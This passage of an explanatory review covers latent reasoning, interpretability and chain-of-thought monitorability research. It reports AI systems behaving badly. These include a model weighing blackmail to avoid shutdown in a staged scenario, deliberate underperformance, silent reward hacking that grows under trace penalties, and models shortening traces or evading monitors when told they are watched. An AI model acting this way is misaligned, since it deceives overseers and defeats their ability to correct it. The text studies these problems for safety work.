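Width mattered more than depth. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with 2 layers and 768 numbers per token scored 96%, while the one with 12 layers and 320 numbers per token scored 72%. The deeper model still scored 70% without its continuous thoughts. The advantage of width makes sense if the vector has to hold many nodes at once, because a shorter vector leaves less room to keep them apart.

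Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also examined Soft Thinking, which needs no extra training and feeds the model an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. In QwQ-32B, this produced almost the same activations as the single likeliest token, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. This was partly because one token usually held most of the weight. The weights had a mean entropy of 0.18, slightly less than that of a 95:5 split between two tokens. When the mixture did contain several tokens, they were often punctuation marks or prepositions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel search would require a superposition of whole strategies, which their token-based measurements might not detect.

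### Backtracking without text

Looped models offer another way to reason without words. They pass the activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one called Huginn-0125, which has 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers runs over and over, and two final layers turn the result into word probabilities:

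hᵢ = R(hᵢ₋₁)

pᵢ = softmax(C(hᵢ))

Here h is the activations, R is the repeated block, C is the final layers and i counts the repetitions. Huginn's developers trained it with a random number of repetitions, so the final layers can handle the activations from any repetition. Each pᵢ is what the model would output if it stopped after i repetitions, so no separate probe is needed.

Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and tracked the probability of each option over 30 repetitions. They averaged the results over 25 random orderings of the options. One question was what starfish are classified as. The four options began with similar probabilities, then "fish" became the most probable, and finally the model switched to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

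Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three repetitions in a row, a different answer later led for at least three, and the second was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, and the new answer was correct 52% of the time. They compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, for four options. But their three categories of abandoned answer are all wrong options and add up to 100%, so chance would be 33%. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, or the count leaves out those cases, in which backtracking did harm.

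Cases with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy, but Cui and Ye don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points. If 52% of the backtracking cases ended correctly, the others were right about 39% of the time if the difference is relative, and 18% if it is in percentage points. A relative difference is more likely, since 18% would be worse than guessing. Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The model may backtrack on questions it can answer but that have a plausible wrong option, and never backtrack on questions it can't answer. Forcing the model to keep its first answer on the same questions would be a better test.

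To see whether the search adapts to difficulty, they replaced the wrong options with ones unrelated to the question. They treated exploration as over once the probabilities had almost stopped changing for three repetitions in a row. They state in the abstract that the implausible options shortened exploration by 54%, but in the body of the paper, questions with plausible options took 54% more steps, which means the implausible options shortened exploration by about 35% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.54). When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out through all 30 repetitions.

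The model clearly takes longer to settle when the options are harder to tell apart. The early, nearly even probabilities may not represent exploration, because a model that had not yet begun to compare the options would also produce them. The later switches are better evidence of search, since one answer had to lead for several repetitions before another replaced it.

### Steering a search that has no words

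*Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (Corbett, Sood and colleagues, 2026), listed by the ICML conference, goes further by steering this kind of search. It uses the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network for solving puzzles. The model keeps a draft answer, such as a filled-in Sudoku grid, and a set of internal numbers, and repeatedly updates both. It also has a component that estimates whether the current draft is correct, which its designers included so that the model could stop early.

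Without retraining the model, Corbett and colleagues changed how it runs:

1. Start 16 copies of the model on the same puzzle, with equal weights.
2. Add a little random noise to each copy's internal numbers at every update, so that the copies drift apart.
3. After each round of updates, multiply each copy's weight by q^β, where q is the copy's own estimate that its draft is correct and β controls how much that estimate counts.
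4. If a few copies hold most of the weight, duplicate those and drop the weakest.
5. After 48 rounds, return the draft with the highest weight.

With β = 0.25, the weight of a copy that rates its draft at 0.9 grows by a factor of 1.7 per round relative to that of a copy that rates its draft at 0.1. After five such rounds, the first copy's weight is about 16 times the second's.

The table compares this method with others by the percentage of puzzles solved. PPBench is a set of four kinds of pencil puzzle. The last row counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 16 copies was correct.

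| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | PPBench | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9 | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| One copy with noise | 84.3 | 63.6 | 85.2 |
| Most common answer of 16 | 96.8 | 67.7 | 86.0 |
| Highest final estimate of 16 | 98.1 | 79.5 | 86.9 |
| Full method | 98.0 | 77.9 | 85.6 |
| Any of 16 correct | 98.1 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

On Sudoku, most of the gain comes from having 16 varied attempts, since a plain vote already reaches 96.8%. On PPBench, the model's estimates matter much more. Steering along the way adds nothing over choosing the copy with the highest estimate at the end, though it might help when the estimates are unreliable. After the researchers added heavy noise to the estimates, a related rule that sums them over all rounds solved 84% of the Sudokus that the original model had failed, compared with 65% for the final estimate alone.

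On the mazes, some copies found solutions that the original model missed, but the estimates were too similar to pick them out. Corbett and colleagues derived a limit on how far steering can shift weight towards correct copies:

shift ≤ (β ÷ 2) × spread of the scores

The scores are log q, and the spread is their standard deviation across the copies. For the mazes, the spread was at most 0.04, so with β = 0.25, one round could shift the weight by at most half a percentage point. A developer can calculate the spread without knowing the answers. A large spread doesn't guarantee success, because the estimates could be confidently wrong.

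The method requires 16 times as many model calls, but took only about four times as long when the copies ran in parallel. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) instead builds the randomness into training and reports 86.6% on Sudoku-Extreme with one sample and 96.1% with parallel sampling. A person could inspect the candidate grids in either system, but the steps that turn one grid into the next are not in words.

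### Reading unspoken words in Claude

Anthropic has developed a way to read some of what its much larger models compute without writing it down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output at that position and later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. The readout for an activation h is then

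softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last layer into word scores, and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the readout even though the model writes only "8".

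To check whether the model uses these words, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one for another inside the activations. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the activations that the lens can express, and compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think the brain uses to share information between its systems. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time. When the researchers suppressed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

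The lens can show the intermediate results of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the readout was 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. But this calculation has only one path, so it doesn't test whether the lens can also show the branches that a model drops during a search.

There is little evidence on dropped branches. In one experiment, Claude read how its last choice had turned out and had to consider whether to repeat it or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only words for the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens readout. Swapping those words reversed Claude's choice, so the readout had shown the chosen strategy, with little sign of the rejected one. When Claude counted the characters in a line, "forty" appeared along with 39, 41, 43 and "fifty", but these look more like uncertainty about one estimate than separate approaches. When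 Claude had to name a sport or an animal, the lens ranked the possible answers in much the same order as the output probabilities did, so it revealed few alternatives that the output probabilities would not.

A possible exception comes from the staged email scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so in Anthropic's ordinary runs, yet "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout as it processed the emails, as did "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed "fake", "fictional" and similar words, Claude sometimes threatened blackmail, so its recognition that the scenario was staged seems to have affected its decision. We still can't tell from the readout whether Claude considered blackmail and rejected it or only recognised that the emails provided the means.

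### From a few options to an open search

These methods work best when researchers know what the candidates are. Cui and Ye tracked four answer options, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tracked the nodes of a small graph, and Corbett and colleagues could decode a complete grid at every step. On an open mathematics problem, nobody has a list of the approaches a model might consider. Training a probe for one approach also requires examples of activations where the model is considering it, which are hard to collect if the approach is new.

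The J-lens needs no such list, but its vocabulary consists of single tokens. It might show "induction" while a model works on a proof, but it could not distinguish induction on the number of vertices from induction on the number of edges unless "vertices" or "edges" also appeared. Even then, a reader would have to guess how the words fit together. A list of words also doesn't record which idea the model tried first or why it gave one up.

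A readout may correctly identify a representation that the model isn't using for its current task. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether Claude had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. Replacing the "Spanish" representation with "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. A probe would have found "Spanish" in all three tasks, although the model relied on that representation in only two. By contrast, adding Ward and colleagues' backtracking vector changes the model's behaviour, but the vector is a poor guide to what the model will do on its own.

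To show that a model really considered an approach and dropped it, researchers would need to find the approach in the activations, change it there, and see the later search change. Gurnee and colleagues' swaps do this for single concepts in short questions. Doing it for a long proof attempt would be much harder, because the model might return to the same idea by another route, as it does when researchers delete a sentence from its trace.

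## Tests of whether monitors can follow frontier models' reasoning

Researchers cannot yet read an open-ended search from a model's activations, so developers rely heavily on monitors, usually other language models, that read a model's trace and check its actions. OpenAI, Google and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, have tested how much these monitors can detect in frontier models, whose full traces outsiders rarely see. The results were fairly reassuring at the end of 2025. A year later, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

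### OpenAI's monitorability suite

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments between them. Each one tests whether a monitor can detect a particular property of a model's behaviour. To score the monitor, the researchers need to know the right answer, which is difficult when the property is something like "a hint influenced the model". They get their answers in three ways:

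- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to find evidence of the hint's influence.
- Process evaluations use mathematics and physics problems with only a few valid solution paths, which human experts list in advance. A model that answers correctly should have followed one of them, and the monitor has to find evidence that it did.
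- Outcome-property evaluations use tasks where the result reveals the property. If a coding task is impossible and the tests still pass, the model must have subverted the tests.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on the suite, score a monitor by

score = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true-negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the first kind and clears 95% of the second scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. (The intervention evaluations use an adapted version.)

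They chose this over F1, a more common measure, because F1 changes with how often the property occurs. Suppose a monitor is right 99% of the time, both when a model cheats and when it doesn't. If half the cases involve cheating, the monitor's F1 is 0.99. If only 1% do, its F1 drops to 0.66, because half its alarms are now false. The product of the two accuracy rates is 0.98 both times. This makes it fairer for comparing models that cheat at different rates, but it also hides the higher share of false alarms, which an overseer would care about.

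The score measures the model and its monitor together. Guan and colleagues give the example of an accurate trace in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

GPT-5 Thinking, used as the monitor, did much better when it read only the trace than when it read only the actions and final answers. It usually did best when it read everything. Most frontier models were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", although scores were very low on one test of whether a trace shows that the model is trying to please the user. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. That comparison is less convincing because the monitor was also an OpenAI model and may read traces from its own family more easily. Guan, Wang and colleagues have since released most of the datasets and the scoring code (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*,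 2026), so others can repeat the tests with different monitors.

### Longer traces and smaller models

Scores generally rose when the researchers let a model reason for longer, probably because a model that writes more leaves less of its reasoning in its activations and has more chances to mention what influenced it. The extra text could also cause false alarms, but those lower the score, so on balance it helped the monitor.

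A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it about the property the monitor was trying to detect, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. Giving the monitor the model's reasoning about this follow-up question raised the scores, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly at first. Giving it only the new answers helped less, which suggests that the reasoning revealed more than the answers did.

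Longer traces are not reliably easier to monitor across different settings, though. In the Anthropic hint experiments, traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a study of how RLVR changes monitorability, found that harder tasks were consistently less monitorable, and that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce the gains in monitorability even when accuracy improves. Hard problems tend to produce long traces, so the longest traces in a collection may be the hardest to monitor, even though letting one model reason longer on the same task may help a monitor.

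The same paper found that monitorability improved as the entropy of the responses fell, and suggests that RLVR makes models easier to monitor by concentrating them on narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. If so, diversity collapse helps overseers, and methods that widen a model's search might make its traces harder to monitor. However, the evidence is only an association. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without an exploration bonus and compare the monitor's scores.

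Model size also matters, because a larger model does more computation for every token it writes and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models with equal average scores on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks.

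A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. In an invented example, a large model solves 70% of problems with 500-token traces, and a smaller one needs 3,000 tokens to do as well. The smaller model takes longer and uses more compute in total, but more of its work is in the text. The developer also gives up some accuracy, because the larger model would have done even better with the same extra compute. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

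The researchers trained each size only once, and one of the middle models was well off the trend. The benchmarks also resembled the training tasks, so the trade could look worse on unfamiliar problems. The trade isn't available for problems that only the largest model can solve.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. Guan and colleagues found these trends somewhat encouraging but warned that much larger runs might behave differently.

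### Models that can control their traces

Monitoring would become less reliable if models could reshape their traces at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, measures this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply.

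Current frontier models in that study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 36.1%, and that models were much better at following such instructions in their final answers. In one case, GPT-5.2 used the forbidden word "XOR", flagged the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports a very different result. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the figures for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

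| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The length range matters because OpenAI's March study found that control declines as models reason for longer. The Decoder's figure of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking doesn't belong in this table because it is for traces of 10,000 characters, probably more than 2,000 tokens. The 60.9% may likewise overstate how well Astra could control a very long search.

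Astra may not have been the first model with this much control. Cheng (2026) wrote in October, in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher on CoT-Control than all current models. Nobody had noticed when that model came out, because CoT-Control did not exist yet.

Following many of these instructions would barely make a trace harder to monitor. A search written in lowercase is as readable as any other, and a model can avoid the word "chromosome" while still showing every branch it tried. A high score shows that a model can follow instructions about its trace, but not that it hides anything without being asked.

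Other results from the same card are more worrying. According to Financial Express, Astra sometimes wrote much shorter traces when researchers told it that someone was monitoring its traces. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. Monitorability fell further when researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring. Even on OpenAI's standard tests, Astra was less monitorable than earlier models. According to the card, as quoted in the post *astra is hard to monitor*, this was because its trace contained less evidence of its misbehaviour.

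Astra also did well on several broader safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many higher-severity misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on reading traces, a less monitorable model would receive fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

### Reasoning without a trace

Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined where these changes come from. It studied trace control and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning. The better a model is at solving problems this way, the less it needs the trace as working memory.

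Models got better at reasoning without a trace when their base models had lower perplexity. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, from Understanding AI, describes one recent change at OpenAI that lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token of its trace, a step towards the latent reasoning that researchers have studied in small models. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their traces.

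The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's March study, in which the trace control of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model fell more than tenfold during training. That model trained only on mathematics, while the later study covered OpenAI's own models, so the effect may depend on the tasks, the starting model or the amount of training. Together, the two studies support at most the claim that reinforcement learning can increase trace control.

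OpenAI calls the two abilities "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out all its reasoning, and a model that could disguise its trace may never disguise it. According to Inc. Russia's coverage of the study, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding monitors in some tests. Even a model with no control over its trace may leave out something important.

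OpenAI nevertheless concludes that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. This is plausible because better pretraining is one of the main ways developers improve models, and it also improves silent reasoning. The proxies are less useful for predicting how quickly monitoring will get worse.

Silent reasoning is probably the bigger problem for someone trying to follow a search, because a model can drop approaches without mentioning them even when it isn't hiding anything.

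### A monitor that did worse with the full trace

In OpenAI's own tests, adding the reasoning trace usually helped the monitor. AISI found an exception when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports the result from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the log of actions, and 51% when it also read the full trace.

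Exame doesn't give the false-positive rate, which the scoring formula also needs. But the true-positive rate fell from 0.81 to 0.49 with the trace, so the trace could have improved the overall score only if the monitor had wrongly flagged about 40% or more of the innocent records without it. A monitor with that many false alarms would already have had little practical use.

The card does not state how many records AISI compared or explain why the monitor got worse. If both percentages were calculated by counting records in the same set, that set must have contained at least 37 records, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, many of the records could have come from a few similar scenarios, which would make the evidence much weaker than the count suggests.

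AISI suggests that the failures may be correlated, with models from one family sharing similar blind spots. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same monitor caught most of the violations when it read only the actions, so something in the trace must have changed its judgement. Exame suggests that the trace may contain a plausible justification for an action that the monitor should have investigated. A monitor from the same family might be especially likely to accept that justification. AISI could have checked this with monitors from other companies, but OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full traces only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

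The result therefore applies to one pair of models in one simulation. It does not overturn the finding in *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, that monitors do better with traces than with actions alone. The card's overview is mixed too. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests, but adds that monitors with both traces and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Developers can no longer assume that more text always helps a monitor, so they should test it with and without the trace before relying on it. One precaution would be to run both versions and investigate whatever either flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

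### How rewards can remove the evidence

A developer who finds a reasoning trace in which the model plans to cheat may want to penalise such traces during training. But this could teach the model to keep cheating without writing about it.

Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 when all the tests pass, and the developer subtracts 0.5 if the trace mentions cheating. In a group of four rollouts, two honest attempts fail and earn 0, one cheats openly and earns 0.5, and one cheats silently and earns 1. Under GRPO, the advantages are −0.90 for each honest attempt, +0.30 for the open cheat and +1.51 for the silent one. Training makes both kinds of cheating more likely, but it reinforces silent cheating five times as strongly.

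Google reports something similar in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes. Its researchers analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the reward process had access to the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks that were silent, meaning that the model did not write about them, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common.

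If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. Hacks that a reader could find in the traces would fall from about 89 to 80, so someone who counted only those would think the model was behaving better. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible to the reward process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison is the best evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline. But it includes only one small run of each kind, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full-scale model.

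According to *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought*, models trained with reward pressure on their traces learned to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments, but their traces stayed readable in others. The GRPO example suggests that models learn to hide their reasoning only if the task reward favours a behaviour that the trace penalty discourages them from mentioning. If the tests in that example could not be cheated, the model would have little to hide under the same penalty.

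Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI found that it had graded reasoning traces while training some of its models, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research's reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

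### Training for more informative traces

If training can make traces less informative, it may also be able to make them more so. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards traces for containing information about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information, which for a given prompt is

average of log [p(output | prompt, trace) ÷ p(output | prompt)]

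The numerator is the probability of the output given the trace, and the denominator is its probability given the prompt alone, averaged over the traces the model might write.

Suppose a model fixes a bug honestly half the time and cheats the other half. If its trace always reveals which it will do, the mutual information between trace and behaviour is log(1 ÷ 0.5), or 0.69. If the trace makes the behaviour only 80% predictable, the mutual information is 0.8 × log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2 ÷ 0.5), or 0.19. If the model writes the same trace in both cases, the mutual information is zero.

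The reward requires no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour. This avoids the problem in the Gemini run, because a model gets no reward for making its trace look innocent and gets more when an honest fix and a cheat have different traces.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. All three became easier to monitor. On models with undamaged traces, monitors and activation probes became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the traces became more relevant to the final answers. The results are encouraging, but the researchers had caused the damage deliberately. A frontier model that has become hard to monitor through better pretraining may be more difficult to repair.

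Mutual information also doesn't guarantee that a person or a monitor can understand the trace. A private code that perfectly distinguished honest fixes from cheating would score 0.69 in the example, the same as plain English. The reward alone therefore could not show that the traces had become more readable, which makes Bakker and Anwar's tests with monitors essential evidence.

The objective has a more basic limit for reading a search, because it gives a model no reason to record the branches it dropped. In the 24 puzzle, the trace "(11 − 5) × (8 ÷ 2)" already contains the full answer, so adding the failed attempt with 8 − 2 = 6 would not increase the reward.

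### Detecting misconduct and reconstructing a search

Most of the tests prioritise detecting mistakes or unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect these from a model's reasoning and actions. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended, but its examples are also mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

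A monitor can score well on these tests with a poor understanding of the search, because one line of a trace can be enough to reveal the behavior it is looking for. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model that is deliberately underperforming writes "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

The process evaluations come closest to testing that understanding, but they are only two of the suite's 13 evaluations. In one example, a model solves a problem with the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about division with remainders. One trace names the theorem, and another seems to use it in a confusing way without naming it. To score well, the monitor has to find the successful path, but it doesn't have to identify which other theorems the model tried, in what order, or why it gave them up. The evaluations also cover only correct answers to problems whose solutions experts have already listed,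 so they can't test whether a monitor would recognise a new approach.

Suppose an agent considers two ways to speed up a program, one safe and one that risks corrupting data, and chooses the safe one. A monitor looking for misconduct correctly reports nothing. An overseer might still want to know whether the agent rejected the risky option because it could corrupt data or only because it was slower, since the reason could help predict what the agent will do next time. Similarly, a scientist may want to know whether a model tested a promising idea and refuted it or never thought of it.

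A monitor can also question the model afterwards, and OpenAI's follow-up questions worked fairly well for hints. But when Lu and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a complete list of the expressions it had tried in a puzzle, it could recall only a few. A follow-up question might also prompt a model to invent alternatives it never considered.

A proper test of reconstruction would ask a monitor to list the approaches a model considered, then score both the approaches it missed and the ones it made up. On a puzzle, researchers could at least compare the list with the puzzle's known search tree. They would still need to know which branches the model visited, and the trace won't show a branch that the model dropped without writing about it. OpenAI used planted hints and impossible tasks because of the same problem. Researchers can infer the label from the model's behaviour in those cases,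 but not for a branch that had no effect on the answer.

Monitors' detection scores on tests may not carry over to ordinary use. In a November 2026 OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions analysed. If that suspicion changes how openly a model reasons, test results will overstate or understate how much a monitor would see in normal work.
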